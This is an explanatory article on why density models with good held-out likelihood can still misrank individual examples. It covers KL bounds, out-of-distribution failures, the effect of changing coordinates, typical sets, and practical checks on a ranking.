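# Can a density model that fits held-out data well still rank individual examples wrongly, and how can you check?

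## What a density model reports and what a ranking asks of it

A density model scores every possible input by how probable it is under the distribution the model has learned. The input may be a sentence, an image, a brain recording or a row in a table. Researchers fit such models to a sample of data and judge them by their average score on further data from the same source. Many uses also require the model to put individual inputs in the right order, which a good average does not guarantee. For example, a bank that screens payments for fraud wants the strangest few at the top of a list, and an engineer who cleans a text collection wants to drop the worst documents.

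### Probability, density and log-likelihood

When the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, the model gives each one a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. For continuous inputs, the model gives a density instead. Suppose adult height follows a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The probability that somebody is exactly 170 cm tall is zero. The curve's value at 170 cm is a density, about 0.040 per centimetre. Multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval around 170 cm gives the probability that an adult's height falls within that interval, so about 4% of adults measure between 169.5 and 170.5 cm. At 190 cm the density is 0.0054 per centimetre, roughly seven times lower.

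A density has units, and it can exceed one. When heights are measured in metres instead of centimetres, the density at the mean becomes 4.0 per metre. For this reason, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) caution in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* against reading the model's density at a single point as a probability. Only the integral of the density over a region is a probability. The change of units doesn't affect how the heights rank by density, because every density grows by the same factor of 100.

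Probabilities and densities for large inputs often become too small or too large to handle, so practitioners take logarithms. The log-likelihood of an example is the logarithm of the probability or density that the model assigns to it. It is measured in nats for natural logarithms and in bits for base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A height of 170 cm has a log-likelihood of −3.22 nats, or −4.65 bits, and 190 cm has −5.22 nats. Because a higher density always has a higher logarithm, sorting inputs by log-likelihood gives the same ranking as sorting them by density.

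Density models of images are usually scored in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of input values. Lower scores are better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely scores 8. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It averaged 3.464 on test images, or about 10,640 bits per image. Dividing by the number of values makes large differences look small. A gap of 0.01 bits per dimension between two such images is about 31 bits, or a factor of almost two billion in density.

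Pixel values are integers, so a continuous density can reach an arbitrarily high log-likelihood, even on test data, by forming ever narrower spikes on the integers (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015, *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*). The standard remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. The average log-likelihood on the noisy data then cannot exceed that of a matching discrete model, which gives each integer image the total probability of all its noisy versions. The discrete model's average negative log-likelihood in bits is the average length to which an ideal coder built on that model could compress an image without loss.

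### Held-out data

A density model's held-out score is the average log-likelihood it assigns to new data from the same source as its training data. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) say that developers must never use the test set to make decisions about the model, and should use a separate validation set instead. They treat a large gap between training and test results as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model does not generalize well to unseen data. Glow scored 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on the test images, a difference of about 240 bits per image.

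For language models, the same quantity is usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a metric for comparing models between developers and as an input to shared safety standards. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer presented the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss but considers it excellent for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training.

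### Which models give a number per example

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, sort generative models by whether their likelihood is exact, approximate or missing.

Autoregressive models treat an input as a sequence and assign each element a probability conditioned on the ones before it. Summing the logarithms of these probabilities gives the exact log-likelihood of the input. Most language models are autoregressive.

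Normalizing flows, such as Glow, learn an invertible map between the data and a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. The log-likelihood of an input is the log density of the point it maps to, plus a correction for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around the input. This log-likelihood is also exact.

A variational autoencoder models each input as generated from hidden variables. Computing the exact log-likelihood would require integrating over all possible values of those variables, which is intractable, so a second network, the encoder, estimates which values are likely for a given input. Training then maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the bound and the exact log-likelihood depends on the encoder's error on each input, so it can differ between examples.

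Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise, and they provide a similar lower bound on the log-likelihood. One can also compute a log-likelihood, much as in a flow, by integrating a differential equation that describes the path from noise to data. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on brain recordings, does this with flow matching, a closely related kind of model.

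Energy-based models output a single number for each input, the energy, which is lower for more probable inputs. The density is exp(−energy) divided by the total of exp(−energy) over all possible inputs. That total is normally infeasible to compute, so the model doesn't supply a held-out score. But the total is the same for every input, so the energies still rank inputs by density. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model with a good held-out score ranks examples wrongly.

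Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a second network, which is trained to tell generated samples from real data. They define no explicit density, so they cannot rank inputs by density.

### What the average measures

Write p for the true distribution of the data and q for the model. Then

average over p of −log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The average negative log-likelihood over the true data equals H(p) + KL(p‖q), which follows from writing log q(x) as log p(x) minus log(p(x)/q(x)), changing the sign, and averaging. H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability of the source itself. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over true data of the log ratio of true density to model density. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to a set of inputs that the source does produce. Entropy does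 not depend on the model, so maximizing the model's average log-likelihood is the same as minimizing the KL divergence.

The entropy of real data is unknown, so a model's average negative log-likelihood alone cannot show whether the model is perfect or ranks some examples wrongly. Suppose a source emits the letters A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that assigns them 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 wrongly ranks B above A, and its average negative log-likelihood is 1.75 bits, of which 0.25 is KL divergence. A perfect model of a different source, which emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, also scores 1.75 bits, because that is the source's entropy.

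For continuous data, even a negative log-likelihood of zero has no special meaning, because the value depends on the units of measurement. A perfect model of the heights above averages 3.72 nats if the heights are in centimetres and −0.88 nats if they are in metres.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, provided that they use the same data in the same units, because the entropy cancels. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models, all scored on one fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Apart from sampling error, those declines are reductions in KL divergence. We cannot tell from the curve how much divergence remains in the newest model.

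### Four purposes of a ranking

People who sort inputs by log-likelihood may be after quite different things.

A ranking may be meant to recover the order of the true densities, that is, which inputs are really rarer than others. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, formalize this goal. For any score, they take the highest-scoring inputs that together account for, say, 90% of the data and measure the volume of the region those inputs fill. The smaller the volume, the better the score. Repeating this for every percentage gives a curve. The scores whose curve is lowest everywhere are the true density and its strictly increasing transforms, up to negligible exceptions on the support (the set of inputs with non-zero density). Only the order of the scores matters, so a model proportional to the square root of the true density ranks every input correctly, even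 though it fits held-out data worse than the true density does.

Another purpose is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The EEG benchmark includes the basic method, which flags low-likelihood samples on the assumption that the model gives higher density to familiar data. This assumption can fail. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that image models ranked images from other sources above images from the source they were trained on. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to fix this problem.

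A ranking may also have to reflect quality or plausibility, as when a program generates twenty candidate answers and keeps the most likely one. Theis and colleagues showed that a model's average log-likelihood and the visual quality of its samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data. For example, a lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but has a poor log-likelihood on unseen ones. This evidence is less direct because it concerns whole models rather than the order of single images, but it removes the main reason for using likelihood as a stand-in for quality.

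Finally, an auditor may want to know which examples were in the training data, perhaps because of a privacy complaint. The relevant measure is an example's memorization score, which is how much its log-likelihood rises when the training data include it. A model that matched the true distribution exactly would rank all inputs correctly by density, but it would be useless to the auditor because its training examples would score no differently from new ones. Memorizing part of the training set makes a model more useful to the auditor but distorts its density ranking.

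### Counting wrongly ordered pairs

Measuring a ranking requires a statistic that depends only on the order of the scores. The usual choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the area as the chance that a random member of the group that should rank high scores above a random member of the group that should rank low.

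Their example comes from radiology. A reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). That makes 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. Counting 1 for each pair in which the abnormal scan was rated higher and 0.5 for each tie gives a total of 2,642, so the AUC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893. The standard error was 0.032, so a hundred or so examples give only a rough estimate of the AUC.

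With a density model, log-likelihood replaces the radiologist's rating as the score. Adding a constant to every log-likelihood, or doubling them all, leaves the order and therefore the AUC unchanged. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means that the order is wrong more often than right. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is one minus the AUC, or about 0.107 for the radiologist. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) calls this share the ranking risk.

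The AUC has two practical limits. First, it requires two groups with a known correct order between them. A ranking by true density has no such groups, so checking it means counting wrongly ordered pairs directly. This is possible only when the true densities are known, usually because the data is synthetic. Second, the AUC weights every pair equally, but an analyst who reads only the hundred least likely payments doesn't care about the order of the rest.

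One would run the checks on a ranking in this order:

1. Make sure that the per-example numbers are comparable, with the same units and preprocessing throughout and no mixing of exact values with bounds.
2. Compare the histograms of log-likelihood for training and test examples.
3. Retrain the model, with other random seeds and with some examples left out, to find memorized examples and unstable ranks.
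4. Search for kinds of example that the model has missed.
5. Look at the most and the least likely examples.
6. Test the ranking on pairs whose right order is known.

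## Why a good average score leaves the order of examples open

A model's held-out score falls short of the best possible score by KL(p‖q), which is an average over all the data. Very different errors on individual examples can produce the same average. The model's error on an example x is log q(x) − log p(x), so an error of +t means the model overrates x by t nats, and −t means it underrates x by the same amount.

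Suppose x is truly more probable than y. The model puts them in the wrong order when its signed error in log-probability on y exceeds its error on x by more than the true gap, log p(x) − log p(y). An error shared by all examples therefore doesn't change their order, and even a large difference in errors doesn't reverse a pair whose true gap is larger.

### How much of the data a model can overrate

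A model's probabilities sum to one, which leaves little room for overrating real data. The average of q(x)/p(x) over the true distribution is

Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over all inputs with p(x) > 0 (for densities, integrals replace the sums). The total is below one if the model spends some probability on inputs that the source never produces. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach a value c in at most a fraction 1/c of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. Setting c = e^t gives

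share of the data overrated by t nats or more ≤ e^(−t).

So any model, however poorly it fits, can overrate at most 0.7% of the data by 5 nats or more, and at most 45 examples in a million by 10 nats or more.

Statisticians use the same fact to test hypotheses. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) treats a large ratio q/p as evidence against p, because large ratios are rare when p is true. Grünwald (2008) calls the bound the no-hypercompression inequality in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*. It implies that a compressor built on the wrong distribution can beat the ideal one by 10 bits or more on at most one input in 1,024.

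The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. According to *Improved thresholds for e-values* (2024), equality requires a ratio that takes only two values, here e^t for a fraction e^(−t) of the data and zero for the rest. Such a model would give zero density to nearly all real data, so its KL divergence would be infinite. A model with a finite divergence can approach the bound but not reach it.

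### How much of the data a model can underrate

The limit on underrating is far looser. The KL divergence is the average of log p(x)/q(x), which equals the average underrating minus the average overrating, if each average counts zero for the examples on the other side. The average overrating is the area under the curve that shows, for each t, the share of data overrated by more than t. That curve lies on or below e^(−t), and the area under e^(−t) from zero upwards is 1. The average underrating is therefore at most KL + 1, and Markov's inequality gives

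share of the data underrated by t nats or more ≤ (KL + 1)/t.

With a KL divergence of 50 nats, this allows the model to underrate 10% of the data by 510 nats, since 51/510 = 0.1. The model could overrate the same share by at most 2.3 nats.

Jain, Radhakrishnan and Sen (2007), in *A theorem about relative entropy of quantum states*, proved this inequality in bits by a different route. They split the outcomes into those that q badly underrates and the rest. Merging outcomes never increases the KL divergence. If the underrated group has true probability b, it contributes at least b·t, and the other group contributes at least (1 − b) log(1 − b), which is greater than −1. In nats, that last term is also at least −b, which gives a tighter limit for accurate models, b ≤ KL/(t − 1) when t > 1. With a KL divergence of 0.05 nats, a model can underrate at most 0.6% of the data by 10 nats, while the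 simpler formula would allow 10.5%.

A model can come very close to these limits. Take a random tenth of the possible inputs, lower their log-densities by 501 nats, and multiply the densities of all the others by 1/0.9 so that the total is still one. The KL divergence is 50 nats. If all the true log-densities lie within 501 nats of each other, the model ranks the whole tenth below everything else. In 18% of random pairs exactly one member belongs to that tenth, and in half of these it is truly the more probable one, so the model gets 9% of all pairs wrong. A fraud analyst who reads the least likely tenth of payments would see a random selection. The underrated tenth could also be a whole kind of example that the model has missed.

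### Random errors of a fixed size

Errors can also be spread over all the data. Suppose that the model's log-density is wrong by +d or −d nats, with a coin flip deciding the sign for each input. The resulting densities add up to the average of e^d and e^(−d), which is cosh d, so renormalizing means subtracting log cosh d from every log-density. The coin-flip errors average to zero, and only the subtracted constant remains:

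KL = log cosh d.

For small d this is about d²/2, and for large d it is about d − 0.69.

With d = 50 the divergence is 49.3 nats, or 71 bits, which is 0.023 bits per dimension for a small colour image with 3,072 values. After renormalization, the model overrates half of the images by 0.69 nats and underrates the other half by 99.3 nats, almost as much as the two bounds permit. Two images less than 100 nats apart swap places in the model's ranking if the truly more probable one got the minus sign and the other got the plus sign, which happens in a quarter of pairs.

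The share of wrongly ordered pairs depends on how widely the true log-densities are spread. If they follow a bell curve, the share is as follows.

| Standard deviation of the true log-densities | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 10 nats | 25% |
| 100 nats | 13% |
| 1,000 nats | 1.4% |
| 10,000 nats | 0.14% |

The held-out score is the same distance from the optimum in all four rows.

A gap of 0.023 bits per dimension is small compared with the differences between published results. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) compare models on ImageNet64, a collection of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They warn that the preprocessing, the conversion from continuous to discrete probabilities, and the type of estimate can each shift the score by 0.5 bits per dimension or more.

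Their comparison also suggests that 50 nats is a modest divergence for an image model. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model from 2016, scored 3.57 bits per dimension, and VDM, a diffusion model from 2021, scored 3.40 or better under the same preprocessing. Subtracting the scores cancels the data's entropy, so PixelCNN's KL divergence was at least 0.17 bits per dimension, or roughly 1,400 nats for a colour image of that size.

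### When a wide spread protects the ranking

Real photographs seem to differ enormously in density. Guth and colleagues trained an energy-based model on greyscale ImageNet64 images and computed the log-probabilities of 50,000 test images. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000, or about 32,000 nats. Images with small objects on blank backgrounds were the most probable, and images full of dense texture were the least. An error of 100 nats hardly affects the coarse order across such a wide range.

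Errors of the same size put many more pairs in the wrong order when the distribution is simpler. If an input consists of many independent parts, its log-density is a sum of many independent terms, whose variations largely average out. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the log-density of a random draw has a standard deviation of only 39 nats. The coin-flip errors above would then put 23% of pairs in the wrong order, close to the maximum of 25%.

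The 32,000-nat range is a model's estimate, and the model's errors might have widened or narrowed it. To test the values for individual images, Guth and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data. The two models gave the same image very different log-probabilities when each had 10 or 100 training images, but they nearly agreed when each had 100,000. High-probability images needed more data than the rest to reach agreement. The order is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the training sample. However, both models could share a bias, as the researchers point out, and checking for that would require the true density.

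A wide spread of true log-densities across a collection also doesn't prevent ranking errors among examples whose log-densities are close. Twenty candidate answers to one question, or a hundred near-identical payments, may differ by only a few nats. Errors too small to matter when ranking the whole collection can then determine the order.

### Errors in language models with a known truth

The errors of trained models need not be random. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured these errors using an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output distribution as the true one. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from that distribution and compared the models' estimated probabilities with the true ones on 500,000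 newly sampled sentences.

The new models underrated most of the test sentences. Some underrating is inevitable, because the average error on true data is always −KL. The models also underrated rare sentences more severely than common ones, which is more informative. By itself, this trend would stretch the scale of log-likelihoods without changing the order, because it lowers the scores of sentences that already belong at the bottom. The order changes only when individual sentences deviate from the trend.

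But the models also overrated ill-formed sentences, which the researchers made by perturbing well-formed ones. If a model overrates a garbled sentence and underrates a rare but correct one, it can rank the garbled one higher. More training data reduced the underrating but did not eliminate it. These models were small by today's standards, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current ones. Perplexity failed to expose the errors because hardly any held-out sentences are garbled, and that reason still applies to current models.

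### Inputs that the source never produces

The bound on overrating covers only data drawn from the true distribution. Held-out examples come from that distribution too, so they never test the model on inputs outside its support. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) show in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a model can get such inputs wrong with little loss in average score.

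In their example, the true distribution is uniform over a million items, so each has a probability of one in a million. A model takes 1% of the total probability from these real items and spreads it equally over 10,000 foreign items that the source never produces. Each foreign item then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each real item has 0.99 in a million. The model ranks every foreign item above every real one, so the AUC for telling them apart is zero. Yet the average log-likelihood of real items falls by only 0.01 nats, and each sample from the model has a 99% chance of being a real item.

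In general, let there be M real items and N foreign ones, and let the model move a share ε of the probability. Each foreign item receives ε/N and each real item keeps (1 − ε)/M, so the foreign items come out on top if

ε > N/(M + N).

The fewer foreign items there are, the less ranking them first lowers the average score. Each case below has a million real items, and the model moves a share N/M of its probability to the foreign items, just above the threshold.

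| Foreign items | Probability moved | Average log-likelihood of real items |
|---|---|---|
| None (perfect model) | 0 | −13.8155 nats |
| 10,000 | 1% | −13.8255 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −13.8165 nats |
| 100 | 0.01% | −13.8156 nats |

The paper's own table labels these values as negative log-likelihoods, which would be positive.

A model can also place the foreign items well above the real ones. Placing each of them m nats higher lowers the model's average score by log(1 + e^m · N/M) nats, where N is the number of foreign items and M is the number of real ones. With 100 foreign items and a million real ones, placing the foreign items 5 nats higher lowers the average score by about 0.015 nats.

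For continuous data, volumes replace the counts N and M, and in high dimensions these can differ by huge factors. Of the roughly 10^7,398 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels, about 17 million are a single solid colour. Zhang and colleagues argue that smooth pictures, such as photographs of house numbers, may also fill a much smaller volume than textured ones. This could explain why image models have ranked some foreign pictures above the kind they were trained on. The explanation assumes that the volumes differ this much and that the true distribution of the training pictures gives the foreign ones zero density. Both assumptions are hard to check.

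Training by maximum likelihood does little to prevent such errors. A model incurs an infinite penalty if it assigns zero probability to real inputs, but a penalty of only −log(1 − ε) nats if it puts a share ε of its probability on foreign inputs. Spreading too widely is therefore safer than spreading too narrowly. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with several clusters. The maximum-likelihood fit covers all the clusters but also puts a lot of probability on the empty regions around them. With two equal clusters, the curve peaks midway between them, where there may be no data.

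A model can have a high held-out score whether or not it ranks images from other sources too highly. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model, with an added penalty on the density of such images. The penalty lowered their ranking, while the likelihoods of images from the training source remained high. The model can evidently fit well without the ranking error, but ordinary training did not produce that result.

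### Why samples are a poor guide to the ranking

An obvious way to look for hidden faults is to generate samples from the model and inspect them. Unfortunately, a model can rank real examples well and still produce awful samples. Theis and colleagues demonstrate this with a mixture that has the density

0.01 · g(x) + 0.99 · n(x),

where g is a good model and n is white noise. Ninety-nine of every hundred samples are noise. But the mixture's density is never less than a hundredth of g(x), so no example loses more than log 100 = 4.61 nats. For an image with 3,072 values, that is 0.002 bits per dimension.

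The order of real examples barely changes either. The logarithm of the mixture's density is

log g(x) − 4.61 + log(1 + 99 · n(x)/g(x)).

Suppose g is Glow, which scores 3.464 bits per dimension, against 8 for uniform noise. For a typical photograph, log n(x) is then about 9,700 nats below log g(x), so the last term is practically zero. Every such photograph loses the same 4.61 nats, and their order stays the same. The order changes only among images to which g assigns a density about as low as the noise density or lower, because the mixture raises them all to nearly the same density.

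Noise dominates the samples because there are so many noise images, even though each one has a tiny density. The reverse happens in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the 100 foreign items have the highest probabilities of all but together make up only 0.01% of the samples. The share of samples that come from a region depends on the region's total probability, whereas a ranking depends on the probability per input or per unit of volume.

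The noise also barely affects tasks that start from a real input, such as predicting a label or filling in missing pixels. The mixture weights its two components by how well each fits the input, so for a real photograph nearly all the weight goes to g. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model with terrible samples may still work very well in applications.

Good samples don't guarantee a good ranking either. Theis and colleagues also consider replacing the noise with a component that reproduces training images with imperceptible blur. Then 99% of the samples look real, and the score again falls by at most 4.61 nats. This works for any g, including one that ranks examples badly. A new photograph that doesn't closely resemble any training image gets almost no density from the copies, so its rank among other new photographs still depends on g. Theis (2024) notes in *What makes an image realistic?*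 that a single image drawn from the true distribution cannot be told apart from one drawn from the training set, so someone inspecting samples one at a time would accept the copying model, however badly g ranks new photographs.

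## Whether even the exact density would give the ranking you want

If a model's density equals the true density everywhere, its KL divergence is zero and its ranking contains no estimation error. The ranking may still be wrong for the task, because density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how the inputs are represented.

### The same data in other coordinates

A reparametrization is an invertible change in how inputs are written down, such as recording the logarithm of a quantity. It loses no information. If z = f(x), the density of z is

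p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges small volumes around x. In one dimension, this is simply the steepness of f. The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together. A linear map, such as the change from centimetres to metres, has the same factor everywhere and preserves the order. The factor of a non-linear map varies from point to point, so the order can change.

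A quantity has a standard lognormal distribution if its natural logarithm follows a standard bell curve. Many sums of money have a distribution that resembles this one. The logarithm has slope 1/x, so recording the logarithm instead of the quantity multiplies the density at x by x.

| Value | Density in the original units | Density once logarithms are recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.399 | 0.054 |
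| 0.368 | 0.658 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 2.718 | 0.089 | 0.242 |

The exact density ranks 0.368 above 1 in the original units, but below 1 if the values are recorded as logarithms. Both densities are exact and describe the same distribution. The density ranks values by how close their logarithm is to −1 in the original units, and by how close it is to 0 on the logarithmic scale. The two rankings disagree on 42% of random pairs.

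The lowest-ranked examples change too. In the original units, the least likely 5% are almost all above 5.2. On the logarithmic scale, half of the least likely 5% are above 7.1 and half are below 0.14. A fraud analyst who ranks payments by the density of their raw amounts would therefore hardly ever see a suspiciously small one.

You can't detect this problem from the held-out score. A reparametrization divides the true density and the model's density by the same factor, so their ratio and the KL divergence stay the same. A model that is perfect in one set of coordinates is therefore perfect in all of them. The volume criterion of Clémençon and Thomas doesn't determine which ranking is right either, because it measures volume in the coordinates the user picked.

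Ordinary preprocessing can also change the ranking. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) studied simulated particle collisions, each described by the masses of two jets (sprays of particles). Physicists often take logarithms of these masses because they vary widely. The researchers used a normalizing flow to select the 1% of events with the lowest density, once with the masses and once with their logarithms. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the fitted densities, since the true densities are unknown. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives a similar example for images, where converting pixels from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness can change which samples a likelihood threshold flags.

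### How far the order can change

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turned this observation into a general argument. They note that a perfect classifier would give a photograph the same label whether the file stored raw pixels or an encrypted version, because the label depends on the object in the picture. They propose the same principle for anomalies: with unlimited data and model capacity, a detection method should flag the same examples under any continuous invertible reparametrization of the data. Two propositions in the paper show how badly density ranking violates this principle.

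According to Proposition 1, a suitable reparametrization can produce any scores one likes. Let the true density p be positive throughout a convex region, and let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. The proof leaves every coordinate alone except the last, x_D, which it replaces with

z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt, integrated from 0 to x_D.

The slope of z_D with respect to x_D is p/s. The other coordinates don't change, so the map also scales volumes by p/s, and the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. The map stretches the last axis where p is higher than the desired score s and compresses it where p is lower. The scores needn't add up to one, because the total volume of the new space adjusts.

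In one dimension, setting s = 1 replaces each value with its percentile. All values then have the same density, so density can no longer rank them. Kasieczka and colleagues tried this on artificial data, with normal examples centred on 0 and anomalies centred on 1. A normalizing flow detected the anomalies reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after the change to percentiles.

Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, much as normalizing flows do when they map data to a standard bell curve, doesn't prevent such manipulation in two or more dimensions. By Proposition 2, for any two points inside the region, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh construct this map by first spreading the data uniformly over a cube. They then rotate a small area around the midpoint of the two points, by a half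 turn at the points themselves and by gradually less further out, down to zero at the edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the data remain uniform. Undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the two points exchanged. Knowing that a flow's output follows a bell curve therefore doesn't tell us which inputs belong near its centre.

Nobody would record data with maps like these, but Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in plain pixel values. They draw 15,625 single pixels, each with three colour values. Nearly all are black, with values spread evenly over a cube 10 brightness levels wide. There is about one white pixel for every thousand black ones, and about one pixel in 10,000 is a very dark grey. The white and grey pixels each come from a cube one level wide. The black cube has a thousand times the volume of the white one, so black and white have the same density, about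 0.001. The density of the grey is 0.0001. A viewer sees about 16 white dots on a black field and thinks they are the anomalies. Under the exact density, the white dots rank equal to the black background, and the grey pixels, which look black to the viewer, rank lowest.

Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, rejected an earlier version of the paper mainly because of the invariance principle, according to a review by appliedAI TransferLab, which also finds the principle too strong. In TransferLab's hypothetical example, scientists study a particle whose state is uniform between 0 and 1, except in one unknown interval where particles are half as common. Their instrument reports only each particle's percentile. The percentiles are uniform wherever the interval lies, so no amount of data can reveal it. A method that obeys the principle must treat true states and percentiles alike,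 so it would also miss the interval in the true states, even though a simple histogram of them would find it.

Both propositions still hold despite this objection. If anything, it strengthens the practical point that a method that learns from normal data alone has to rely on a representation, so somebody has to choose a good one. The alternative is to introduce a second distribution and rank examples by the ratio of the two densities, in which the volume factors cancel.

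### Text and other discrete data

Renaming the items in a countable set, such as text strings, doesn't change their probabilities, so the volume factor doesn't apply to text. But someone still has to decide what counts as one item. Le Lan and Dinh list tokenization (how a program cuts text into units), encoding and even the choice of language among the arbitrary decisions that change probabilities.

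Binning a continuous quantity gives discrete probabilities, but their ranking can still depend on how we choose the bins. If we cut the lognormal quantity into bins 0.01 wide, the bin around 0.368 has a probability of 0.0066 and the bin around 1 has 0.0040, so 0.368 ranks higher. If we instead cut its logarithm into bins 0.01 wide, the probabilities are 0.0024 and 0.0040, so 1 ranks higher.

With text, the same problem arises when several strings mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to an answer with only one wording, and a total of 0.4 to a rival answer, split evenly among four wordings. The first answer ranks higher if we compare strings (0.3 to 0.1), but the rival ranks higher if we compare meanings (0.4 to 0.3).

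Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds within each species are equally common, an exact model makes each dog breed 100 times less probable than each cat breed. That ranking helps someone looking for rare breeds, but it is useless for detecting pictures of other species or of furniture. A model with just two categories, dog and cat, would do that better.

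### The peak and the typical set

The exact density can also give its highest rank to an input that practically never occurs. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10^−13. Any particular sequence with 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable, but there are 2.4 × 10^23 such sequences, with a total probability of 9%. Somebody who tosses the coin 100 times will typically see roughly 75 heads. Since the sequences are discrete, their ranking doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

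The continuous counterpart is a standard bell curve in many dimensions. Its density peaks at the centre, but random draws land about √d away from the centre, where d is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, √d is 55.4, and nearly all draws land between 53 and 58 from the centre. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average for random draws, whose standard deviation is 39 nats.

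The typical set is the set of inputs whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance ε of the distribution's average. For the bell curve, this is a thin shell of radius √d. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes flagging inputs outside the typical set, including those with unusually high density. As a parallel to the bell curve, the paper cites an image model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had seen the model generate one.

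Newer models show the same gap. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that a search for the images to which several diffusion models assign the highest density found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a model of faces, log-density had a 97% correlation with the information in an image, measured by compressed file size.

Whether the centre of a bell curve counts as strange depends on what we measure. Most of the probability lies in the shell because most of the volume does, but appliedAI TransferLab points out that probability per unit of volume is still highest at the centre. If we record only the distance from the centre, the volume factor enters the density, which then peaks near √d and falls to zero at the centre. Li and colleagues note that the result changes again if we measure the average of the coordinates, by which the centre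 looks ordinary. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies exactly on the shell, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value.

### Do foreign images truly have high density?

Image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles have ranked photographs of house numbers above them. According to the typical-set explanation, the house numbers may lie in a region where the true density is high but the volume is so small that the source of the training images almost never produces them. If so, a perfect model would rank them just as high.

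The earlier formula for average negative log-likelihood, entropy plus KL divergence, shows that this is possible. If foreign inputs come from a distribution r, their average negative log-likelihood under the true distribution p is H(r) + KL(r‖p). They outrank real data on average whenever this sum is less than H(p). For example, the 75% coin has an entropy of 56.2 nats over 100 tosses. A two-headed coin has zero entropy and a KL divergence of 28.8 nats from the 75% coin, so under the 75% coin's distribution, its results score far higher on average than the 75% coin's own results. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) therefore warns against using likelihood for detection without accounting for the entropy of the incoming data.

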